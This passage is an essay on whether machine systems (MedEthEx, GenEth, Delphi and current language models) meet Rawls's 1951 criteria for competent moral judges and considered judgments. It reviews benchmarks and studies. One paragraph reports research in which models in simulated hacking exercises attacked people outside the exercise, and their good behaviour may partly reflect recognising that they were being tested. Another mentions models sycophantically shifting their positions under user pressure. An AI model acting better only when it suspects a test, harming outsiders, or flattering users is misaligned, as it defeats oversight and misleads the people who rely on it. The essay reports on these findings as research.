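Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, first wrote a program that used arithmetic to apply utilitarianism. They abandoned the theory because they agreed with most ethicists that it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. But Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program meant to supply one.

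MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The user scores each action from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1.

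Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for harm, −2 for benefit and +2 for autonomy, while trying again to change the patient's mind scores +2, +2 and −1. The program subtracts the second set from the first and gets −4, −4 and +3. The ethicists judged that the health worker should accept the refusal. The program received this verdict and three others.

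| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −2 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | 0 | −1 | +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he believes he has no cancer | −1 | −1 | +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably out of depression | 0 | −2 | +1 | Try again |

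The scores in the table are for accepting the refusal. The program then searched for a rule that yields all four verdicts and none of their opposites. Under the rule it found, the health worker should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose a large benefit. Otherwise the health worker should accept. The rule gives an answer for each of the 18 possible combinations of scores.

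The rule is well supported when the patient's decision is fully autonomous. If health workers should accept a refusal that will probably kill the patient, they should also accept one with less at stake. The rule is less well supported for other decisions. Anderson and colleagues say it supports Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them, but another rule fits the four verdicts equally well. Under that rule, harm and lost benefit count equally, and the health worker should try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would bring a combined loss of two points or more. The two rules give different answers when accepting such a decision would cause slight harm and lose no benefit, a case that none of the four verdicts covers. The team reports testing its principle on further cases but doesn't list the verdicts.

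Anderson and colleagues wrote that their method "essentially adopts" Rawls's reflective equilibrium, and that the result lends it credence. They cited the 1951 paper, which does not use that term. Their program is closer to an explication than to an equilibrium, because it changes only the rule when a new verdict conflicts with it.

The judges were the project's ethicist and two philosophers who had written on medical decisions, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, defend relying on specialists, arguing that making ethical decisions every day does not make everyone an expert. Rawls did not require specialist training, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found little benefit from it.

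More seriously, the verdicts were not intuitive in Rawls's sense. The software asks an ethicist to score every duty before saying which action is right. In the antibiotic case, the team also explains its verdict by saying that health workers must respect a competent patient's fully autonomous decision, and the rule then contains that same principle. A verdict reached from a principle can't be evidence for that principle, which was also the problem with the philosophy lecturer who sided with the nurse.

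### GenEth and its test

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to any dilemma between two actions. The ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program builds up the list of relevant duties as it goes. One set of cases concerns when a car should take control from its driver. In one, a driver brakes for a bale of hay while another vehicle follows too closely to stop. Taking control does slightly better at preventing a collision, much better at preventing injury and worse at respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicist judges that the car should take over.

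If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then find a difference between the cases, either a feature that nobody had listed or a finer distinction of degree. This is useful because it makes people say what their disagreement is about. But it assumes that both verdicts were right, whereas Rawls's judges could conclude that one of their verdicts was a mistake.

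To evaluate the rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions from four fields and compared their answers with the program's. The ethicists agreed with it in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. This figure is inflated because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

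The pattern of disagreement matters more for Rawls's purposes. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11, which Anderson and Anderson describe as a consensus. But those 11 questions drew 17 dissenting answers, with no more than two on any one, so the ethicists split three to two on six of them. Without the project's ethicist, those six were ties. By Rawls's stability condition, those questions have no considered judgment. The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. The team had built MedEthEx for this dilemma partly because it expected medical ethicists to agree.

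### Delphi and the crowd

Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021, works on a far larger scale. It takes a short description of a situation and returns a judgment. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's ok" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. On judgments held back from training, Delphi gave the workers' answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period.

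The 2022 revision of the paper names Rawls's 1951 procedure as Delphi's theoretical framework and describes it as "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people". Rawls did want many judges so that personal leanings would cancel out, as Jiang and colleagues say, but he first excluded anyone who was not clearly competent, and then excluded most of the competent judges' judgments. Jiang and colleagues also call the procedure a thought experiment that could not have been carried out with the technology of 1951. But investigators could have started without special technology by using decisions people had already made, as Rawls suggested.

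Nobody selected Delphi's judges by the four marks. Many of the judges may have had all four, but the data do not show which judges did. The marks also have little to do with who signs up for such work. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, note that American crowdworkers tend to be younger, better educated, more liberal and less often non-white than the population.

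The cases come somewhat closer to what Rawls wanted than the trolley problems do. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, trace much of the material to Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, so many of the cases began as actual, familiar conflicts. But Delphi often received only a phrase, such as "giving an ex the cold shoulder". A worker could not find out what the ex had done or hear the ex's explanation. Other entries involve no conflict between people. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk despite an allergy is "it's bad", which Talat and colleagues point out is health advice.

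Talat and colleagues describe how three workers checked whether each of the model's answers was plausible, and two votes were enough. Rawls's 1951 procedure would have thrown out a verdict on which a third of the judges dissented, so it would have given no answer on a question as divisive as abortion. Fraser and colleagues report that for "aborting a baby", an early version of the model output "it's murder" and a later version "it's acceptable". In a 2021 poll they cite, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most.

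Delphi also produces no principles in Rawls's sense. Its generalisations are spread over the 11 billion numerical settings of a neural network, so judges can't discuss them or decide whether to accept them. Fraser and colleagues tried to recover some principles by giving Delphi standard moral questionnaires. Its answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, much as young, liberal, highly educated Americans do. It also classed putting ketchup on a Caesar salad as wrong. Its answers were not always consistent, as it rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows tradition and the claim that such an action may be wrong.

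### Shared prejudice and the turn to 1971

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model built this way will absorb prejudices that the workers share. They say that Rawls foresaw the problem and amended his method in 1971 so that principles of justice and common opinion could correct each other. This history is only partly right, because the 1951 procedure already had two safeguards against prejudice: the filter on judges and verdicts, and the fourth test of a principle. Delphi had neither, so its trouble with prejudice is weak evidence against the 1951 procedure.

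The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), still describes Rawls's method as crowdsourcing but is more careful about what Delphi represents. It says the system predicts the judgments of participants in the United States, most of them educated and white. It mentions critics who question the competence of judges in such studies, and replies that the method is reliable for describing patterns of judgment. The 2022 paper had suggested that, if objective moral truths exist, Rawls's method might converge on them by refining and filtering common sense. The 2025 account of Rawls omits this suggestion, which is sensible because Delphi did little of that filtering.

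Jiang and colleagues also measured prejudice. They combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every denial as an error. Delphi made errors in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. Changing the statements to say that people *should* have these rights reduced the errors to 0.2%, so some of the original denials may have described how the world is. Extra training on judgments about social justice lowered the two error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%.

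Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi with ten rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. It breaks a situation into parts, collects judgments on each from Delphi and from the rules, and searches for the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", it can discard the favourable judgment on achieving a greater good and keep the judgments against killing. The result is more consistent, but it isn't reflective equilibrium, because nobody compares a principle with their own convictions and changes their mind. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi alone does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium, and they offer the hybrid as a first step.

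### Whether an average can be a norm

Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi's designers collect descriptions of what people think and turn them into statements of what is right. This is close to Hare's charge that Rawls was doing anthropology. Talat and colleagues contrast Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. Weighing the ox showed how accurate the average was, but there is no such check for moral questions. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of the Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could reproduce those views as if they were correct. Talat and colleagues add that societies change their moral views through open dispute, and that people can't have such a dispute with an average.

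In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they aim only to describe moral common sense. They note that some philosophers, including Rawls, have thought a method like theirs could yield conclusions about how people ought to act, but they say this would require further arguments, which they do not offer.

The reply is partly right. Predicting that most American crowdworkers would condemn an act is not the same as condemning it, so Talat and colleagues go too far in treating any model that predicts moral judgments as prescriptive. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong" with no mention of crowdworkers. Its designers also used it to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to steer game-playing programs away from harmful actions. In these uses the workers' opinion serves as a norm, and the missing arguments are needed.

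Rawls had at least tried to supply them, and his second test required much of the open discussion that Talat and colleagues ask for. The objection is therefore stronger against Delphi than against the procedure its designers cited.

### What each system kept

| Part of the 1951 procedure | MedEthEx and GenEth | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Judges chosen by the four marks | Dropped, in favour of professional ethicists | Dropped, in favour of available workers |
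| Actual, familiar conflicts | Dropped, since ethicists judged written examples | Kept in part, since many cases began as real quarrels |
| Inquiry and a fair hearing | Dropped | Dropped |
| Stability | Kept as an aim, but a bare majority counted as consensus | Dropped, in favour of majority vote |
| Intuitive judgment | Dropped, since ethicists scored the duties first | Probably kept, since few workers would have applied a theory |
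| Principles that people can apply | Kept | Dropped, except for the rules in the later hybrid |
| Settling new cases | Tested on a few, with five ethicists | Tested on many, against more workers' judgments |
| Principles that correct verdicts | Dropped | Dropped, though the hybrid lets rules outweigh some judgments |

The Andersons had little independent evidence for their principle, though a health worker could use it and a patient could dispute it. Delphi's designers had a vast number of verdicts but no principle. Neither group chose its judges by Rawls's marks of a competent judge, so neither could use his answer when faced with Brandt's question of why anyone should believe the judges.

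## Whether language models have the marks of a competent judge

Delphi returned a phrase such as "it's wrong" and could not discuss its answer. Today's large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text and then further trained to answer requests, can give reasons, respond to objections and list missing facts. A selector can therefore look for Rawls's marks in the system itself as well as in the people whose judgments went into it.

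### Intelligence and knowledge

Rawls asked only for normal intelligence, and current models easily meet that standard. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that they are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. They also have the general knowledge Rawls wanted. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, describes them as having essentially memorized the entire internet.

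But a competent judge must also know the particular facts of the case. The postman could learn them by visiting both flats. A model usually has only what somebody types, so whether it meets this requirement depends on who uses it and how, and on whether it asks for missing facts.

### Performance and competence

In 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing models' moral abilities. According to UAB Reporter, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing those outputs because of morally relevant considerations.

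Suppose two clerks at a food store both give the last parcel to the hungrier of two people. One does so because that person is hungrier, and the other always serves whoever stands on the left. If the two people swap places, only the first clerk will still favour the hungrier person.

Haas and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for testers the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans 2026) describes it as the risk that a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The risk is high because the text that models learn from includes the standard moral test questions and what experts have written about them. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that no model has seen, including an unusual one about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want testers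 to vary the details of each question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model's answer should take the party into account but not whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

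Like Rawls's rule against defining competent judges by their verdicts, this plan keeps a selector from inferring competence merely from answers the selector likes. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reached a similar position in *Beyond Verdicts* after surveying 69 papers. They want testers to stop scoring models against supposedly correct verdicts and to assess the quality and consistency of the models' reasoning instead.

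However, the definition in *Nature* requires appropriate outputs, and the tester has to decide which considerations are relevant. This is easy for the day of the week but much harder for a patient's age, because the two hospitals that disagree about age would also disagree about whether a competent model should respond to it. A tester who wants to stay as neutral as Rawls can vary only details that both sides regard as irrelevant.

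Lazar's own standard departs further from the 1951 procedure. He counts a model's response as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. He says Rawls inspired this approach, but he draws on Rawls's later work about disagreement in liberal democracies. In the Athens of Pericles, the socially acceptable range might have excluded a judge who condemned slavery, but the 1951 rule would not have let a selector exclude anyone on that ground.

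### Why approval is weak evidence

Much of the discussion of models' moral expertise comes from studies of how people rate their advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants in one study rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above other people's. In the other, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Scientific American quotes the preprint's conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral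 reasoning".

The ratings do not support that conclusion, because the raters could only compare the advice with their own moral beliefs. The hospital staff began with the same problem. Dillion and colleagues' title is more carefully worded and refers to *perceived* expertise.

Raters also respond to how an answer is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), by Aharoni and colleagues, people compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing which were which, and preferred GPT-4's. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to style.

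Agreement with popular opinion can also mislead when it is measured by correlation, which can be perfect even if every prediction is too high by the same amount. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two older OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

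### Noticing what matters

Rawls thought that a reasonable person looks for reasons for and against each possible course of action before deciding. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) split this into parts they could test separately. They asked models and people to identify the morally relevant features of a story, say how important each was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall conclusion, and name any further information they would want.

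The team began with 12 stories that other researchers had published. Six models and 22 people recruited online responded to the stories, and the team kept only the best human answer for each one. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without knowing their source. Four of the models did better than the human answers at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any measure. The advantages were modest. GPT-4o had the largest, 0.33 on the team's log-odds scale, which means raters would prefer its list of features to the human one about 58% of the time.

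Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories had made the task too easy. When a man in a story "steals" medicine for his wife, readers can tell from the verb what is at stake. The stories also leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather or the colour of the shop, so readers can assume that everything mentioned matters. The team therefore prepared 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, removed the morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

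On these stories, three of the six models did worse than people at identifying relevant features. Raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the human one only about 41% of the time. Two of the models were also worse at judging how important the features were. All six did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at naming missing information. Professional philosophers also gave answers and did no better than the other people, which fits the earlier evidence that philosophical training adds little.

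Kilov and colleagues concluded that the usual tests overestimate models because the tests point out the relevant details for them. That is plausible, but unlike the old stories, the new ones could not have appeared in any model's training data, which could also partly explain the fall in performance. The experiment also used only 12 stories at a time and relied on raters' preferences, which have the weaknesses already described.

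The result may also be out of date. Lazar, who worked on the 2025 study, reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, models identified much the same features with and without distracting material. He warns that the test may not be hard enough to tell good models apart. He points out that anyone who has reduced a real situation to a story of under 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The hospital staff would do that work each time they typed up a case for a model.

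### The philosophers' checklists

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues built a much larger test, *MoReBench* (2025). They recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy to write checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each. The 23,018 criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations bear on one another, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. One dilemma is about a student who wants to take a German shepherd to college, and one of its criteria is whether the answer honestly assesses if a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog. A language model checks each answer against the dilemma's checklist.

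The method resembles Rawls's, because a score is meant to depend on an answer's reasoning, not its conclusion. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong analyses for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of analyses scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. But the checklists are not fully neutral, because the philosophers had to decide which considerations a good answer would include.

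Chiu and colleagues judged that the leading models still reasoned poorly about morality. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that the models were much better at avoiding harmful recommendations than at weighing considerations against one another. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well a model reasoned about morality, so a selector can't assume that a very intelligent model will also be reasonable.

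Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed the data and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They objected that the philosophers and the models had performed different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might mention, while the models wrote a single answer, which naturally left some of those points out. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, and measured how much of each philosopher's checklist the models' checklists covered.

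| Model | Philosophers' checklist covered by the model's checklist | Score of the model's open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models can identify more of what bears on a dilemma than they include in their open-ended answers. Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the philosophers' considerations, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although it has only 8 billion adjustable parameters, a tiny number by current standards. Its open-ended answers were about 18 points worse.

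Zhu and Lazar favour the explanation that knowing which considerations matter is easy, and that even small models pick it up from ordinary text. A less flattering possibility is that the scoring made it easy for long lists of general items to do well. Each model was told to produce at least 20 items, and a philosopher's criterion counted as covered if any one of them made the same underlying point. Irrelevant items carried no penalty. General items such as "considers everyone affected" and "considers long-term consequences" could therefore match many specific criteria. When Zhu and Lazar instead compared the wording of the checklists across all 500 public dilemmas, only 53.5% of the philosophers' points had a close match, though wording is a crude guide to meaning.

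Comparing a model's checklist for the German shepherd dilemma with the philosophers' checklist for an unrelated dilemma would help to separate these explanations. If the model's checklist still covered 60% of the philosophers' items, most of the 86.2% would reflect generic items. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's checklist appears in another's.

Even a fair measure of coverage would test only part of reasonableness. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that mentioning a consideration is different from using it in reasoning. Someone could list every reason for and against dismissing an employee for lateness and then decide on a whim. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that they did not test whether a model's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

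Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it judged too narrow. Models' average score for open-ended answers then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the criteria did need rewriting, since a good answer about refusing medication need not mention that the therapist would have "an unclear path forward". But nearly every model did well on the rewritten criteria, which makes them of little use for choosing between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0%, about a point below Claude Opus 4.6.

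### Competence as structure

All of these tests need somebody to say what is morally relevant. Libert and colleagues tried to measure competence with almost no moral assumptions by looking only at the pattern of a model's decisions. They placed nine models in three invented jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, the model is a financial company's assistant, and a customer asks how the company uses personal data. The model must either answer the question or send a link to the privacy policy, and the company would prefer the link.

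The team wrote each situation at five levels of seriousness, with five wordings per level that kept every relevant fact the same. They ran the model 100 times on each of the 25 combinations and scored the results on four properties.

- Stability is high if the model chooses an action equally often under every wording. It is 0 if the model always acts under two or three of the wordings and never under the rest.
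- Monotonicity is high if raising the stakes moves the model's choices in one direction only. Apart from a correction for chance, it is the net change from the lowest to the highest stakes divided by the sum of all the changes in between. If a model acts in 90%, 70%, 50%, 20% and then 40% of runs, the net change is 50 points and the total is 90, so the score is about 0.56.
- Decisiveness is high if the model nearly always makes the same choice at a given level of seriousness. If it acts in a proportion *p* of runs, its score at that level is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.64 when *p* is 0.9.
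- Pareto viability uses extra versions of each situation, in which everyone affected prefers the same action and those in charge permit it. If the model chooses that action in a proportion *c* of runs, its score is 2*c* − 1.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four property scores, so a zero on any property makes the total zero. The models' average scores over the three jobs ranged from 0.53 (GPT-5.4) to 0.75 (Kimi K2.6). Scores varied greatly from job to job. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 when deciding whether to intervene in a chemical spill and 0.21 as the financial assistant. Rewording a situation shifted a model's choices by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had shifts of more than 50 points in at least one job.

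Pareto viability is the only property that involves a moral commitment, and the commitment is mild. It also comes closest to testing the open-mindedness Rawls wanted in a judge, since a reasonable person reconsiders when new facts settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored poorly on it as the financial assistant. It kept disclosing the details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its score of 0.43 means it made the choice everyone wanted in only about 72% of the settled cases. Its overall score for the job was still 0.81, the highest of any model, because it scored almost perfectly on the other three properties. The formula therefore rewards firmness more than Rawls would have wanted. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to score well on it could make them rigid.

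They conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that anyone can align with human values. They tested only three situations, which is too few to support that conclusion. They also tested no people for comparison, and people's verdicts change with the wording and from week to week too. They have better support for their more modest claim that a system whose choices depend on the wording cannot be reliably following any moral policy, whatever the right policy is.

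Other researchers use different structural tests. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity, which requires that anyone who ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience also ranks honesty above obedience. Lazar says his group steadily improved one option, for example by increasing the good it did, and checked whether it ever lost more often to the same rival. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model without the later training.

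A selector could use such tests without taking a side in any moral dispute, as Rawls wanted. But the tests can only rule candidates out, because the nobleman who ranks the comfort of the well born above his tenants' hunger could still be stable, monotonic, decisive and transitive.

None of these experiments tests whether a model knows its own leanings and allows for them, which Rawls also required of a reasonable person. Chiu and colleagues found that models favoured some moral theories, particularly Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. A researcher could ask a model to predict which theory its answers to a new set of cases would favour, and compare the prediction with the answers. A correct prediction would suggest that the model knows its leanings but not that it allows for them, since the philosophers who knew about the effect of wording were no less subject to it.

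### Sympathetic knowledge

Sympathetic knowledge is the hardest mark to assess in a machine. Rawls looked for it partly in direct experience of people's interests and partly in the ability to imagine unfamiliar ones, as the postman had to imagine what the audition meant to the student.

Unless current language models have experiences that nobody has yet established, they have never been tired or wanted to pass an audition, so they seem to lack the direct experience that Rawls looks for in a judge. But he set no minimum for direct experience, so imagination might make up for the lack.

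The aim of the test of imagination is to find out what an interest means to the people who have it. The best argument that a model can pass is that models have learned from far more first-hand accounts than anyone could read in a lifetime, including those of night workers, musicians and people in almost every other situation. A model also has no job to protect and no dislike of brass instruments, though its training may have given it other biases.

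Zhu and Lazar's data offer some evidence that language models notice what sympathy is supposed to reveal, such as that a decision would humiliate someone. In the 100 dilemmas they examined most closely, the models' checklists included respect for dignity 50 times where the philosophers' did not, and the reverse happened four times. For humiliation and shame, the figures were 47 and four.

The case against language models begins with human imagination, which extends a person's experience to new objects. The postman can imagine the student's ten years of practice because he has wanted other things for a long time and sometimes failed to get them. If a model has no experience at all, it has nothing to extend, however many descriptions it has read. Rawls also wanted judges to be *anxious* to find out what an interest means to people, and to appraise every interest as carefully as their own. Both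 requirements seem to assume a judge who cares and has interests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) holds that models lack moral competence in the strong sense that requires concern for others.

Freire and colleagues also explain why a model's sympathetic words are poor evidence of understanding. They call the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language "linguistic pareidolia", much as people see faces in clouds. When a neighbour accurately describes the misery of broken sleep, we take it as a sign of understanding, partly because we know that the neighbour sleeps. A model trained on thousands of such descriptions could produce another whether or not it had appraised anything.

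The same doubt applies to the dignity figures, because a model may have learned that good answers mention dignity. The philosophers' checklists more often included case-specific consequences that the models had missed. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write about a band whose singer faces credible allegations, the philosopher's checklist included the point that the other members might be blameless, which is a small but good example of imaginative sympathy. GPT-5.4's checklist left this out, though it did include the possibility that the journalist's lifelong love of the band would bias the decision.

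A selector can test part of this mark without an answer key for moral verdicts. Suppose the nurse and the student each privately write down which compromises they would accept and which losses would hurt most. The nurse might prefer one bad afternoon a week to half an hour of noise every day. A model and several human candidates then interview both of them and predict what they wrote. The nurse and the student are the authorities on what their interests mean to them, so the selector can check the predictions against their answers without deciding whose interest should prevail.

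The test would be more informative with interests that few people have written about, such as a custom observed in one village. If a model did well only on familiar interests, it would probably be repeating accounts it had read. If it did as well on the obscure ones as people who also lacked the experience, it would be hard to argue that only the people had imagined the interest. The selector should also make the interview optional, to see which candidates ask questions unprompted. Kilov and colleagues told their models to name missing information, which tests whether a model can do so but not whether it would without being told.

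Evidence from inside a model could also help. Lazar raises the possibility that moral judgments in these systems involve circuits that work somewhat like human emotions. If researchers suppressed such circuits and the model became worse at predicting what mattered to the nurse, but no worse at arithmetic or grammar, that would be some evidence that its sympathetic answers were more than stock phrases, though it would not show that the model felt anything. Lazar asks whether a competent system without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the family of views on which moral judgment depends on emotion.

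Such tests could establish that a model appraises interests accurately, which is the main reason Rawls wanted judges to have experience and imagination. They could not check the final step, in which the judge asks what would be just if all the conflicting interests were their own. Rawls said only that people *believe* the habits of sympathy are necessary for fair decisions. That belief comes from dealing with human judges, all of whom have interests of their own, and it may not hold for a judge that has none.

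## Whether language models' verdicts count as considered judgments

Even if a language model had all four marks of a competent judge, an investigator would still have to check its verdicts against Rawls's seven conditions, which he wrote for people. Researchers have run experiments on language models that bear on most of these conditions, but they were not testing Rawls's procedure, so applying their results to his conditions is an inference that readers may dispute even if they accept the results.

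### Immunity and having nothing to gain

Rawls wanted judges who had nothing to fear and nothing to gain from a verdict. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a language model has no inherited wealth, citizenship or family status, and suffers no material loss when taxes rise or jobs disappear. A model that settles the quarrel over trumpet practice does not need to sleep in the afternoon or pass an audition. Read literally, both conditions are easier for a model to meet than for any neighbour.

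But Neuman adds that selected texts, human annotation and commercial development all shape a model. In one common training method, people rank a model's answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. Nobody punishes the finished model for a verdict, but this training has already made verdicts the rankers disliked less common.

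Whether this breaks Rawls's immunity condition depends on whether the condition covers only the moment of judging or the judge's whole history. Parents also praise and scold children for their moral opinions, and Rawls did not disqualify judges for that. The comparison with parents works for the trumpet case, since no developer cares who wins. It works badly when the developer is a party to the dispute, for example over whether an AI company may train on a novelist's books without paying, because the company could reward the model for the answer that suits it. A selector could check for this by giving the model the same dispute twice and changing only which company the novelist is suing.

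People also behave differently when they suspect they are being examined, and models may do something similar. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found signs of this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether each model attacked people outside the exercise. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, mentioned in its written reasoning that the exercise might be a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. The team could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

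The same doubt applies to moral interviews. If a model gives different verdicts when its reasoning identifies the interview as a test, those verdicts are a poor guide to what it will decide on the ward. A selector could reduce the problem by using disputes that resemble the model's ordinary work. Rawls also preferred ordinary cases, but for a different reason.

### Actual cases and a fair hearing

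Rawls admitted only actual conflicts of a familiar kind, but most tests of language models use invented ones. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) draws on three collections of test cases, including MoralChoice and Norm Bank. Each MoralChoice case has one short sentence of background and two possible actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. Norm Bank cases average 57 characters, the length of "Is it wrong to read a letter addressed to your neighbour?" A question that short leaves out facts a careful judge would want to know, such as who delivered the letter to the wrong door and whether it looked urgent.

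The third collection comes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Its 250 posts average 2,158 characters, or nearly a page, and the quarrels are presented as real. They nearly meet Rawls's requirement of an actual, familiar conflict, but they fail his requirement of a fair hearing, because only one party writes the post. The model can choose from five verdicts, one of which is that it needs more information. This is often the right response, but nobody then supplies the information.

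People also take their own disputes to chatbots, so an investigator with their permission could collect verdicts on moral problems as they arise in daily life, which is what Rawls wanted. But the model may get only one party's account, as when the nurse types in a complaint about the noise while the student is upstairs practising. Models are also prone to sycophancy, which *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes as adjusting a stated position to fit apparent pressure from the user. A model might therefore side with the nurse in one conversation and with the student in another.

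An investigator could have each party describe the quarrel to the model separately, and then hold a third conversation in which both take part and the model can question them. Only the third verdict would meet Rawls's condition. The first two would show how far the model favours whoever is describing the quarrel.

### Certitude

Rawls used "certitude" to mean that the judge feels sure. Nobody has established whether language models feel anything, so an investigator needs a substitute, such as a model's stated confidence or how often it gives the same verdict.

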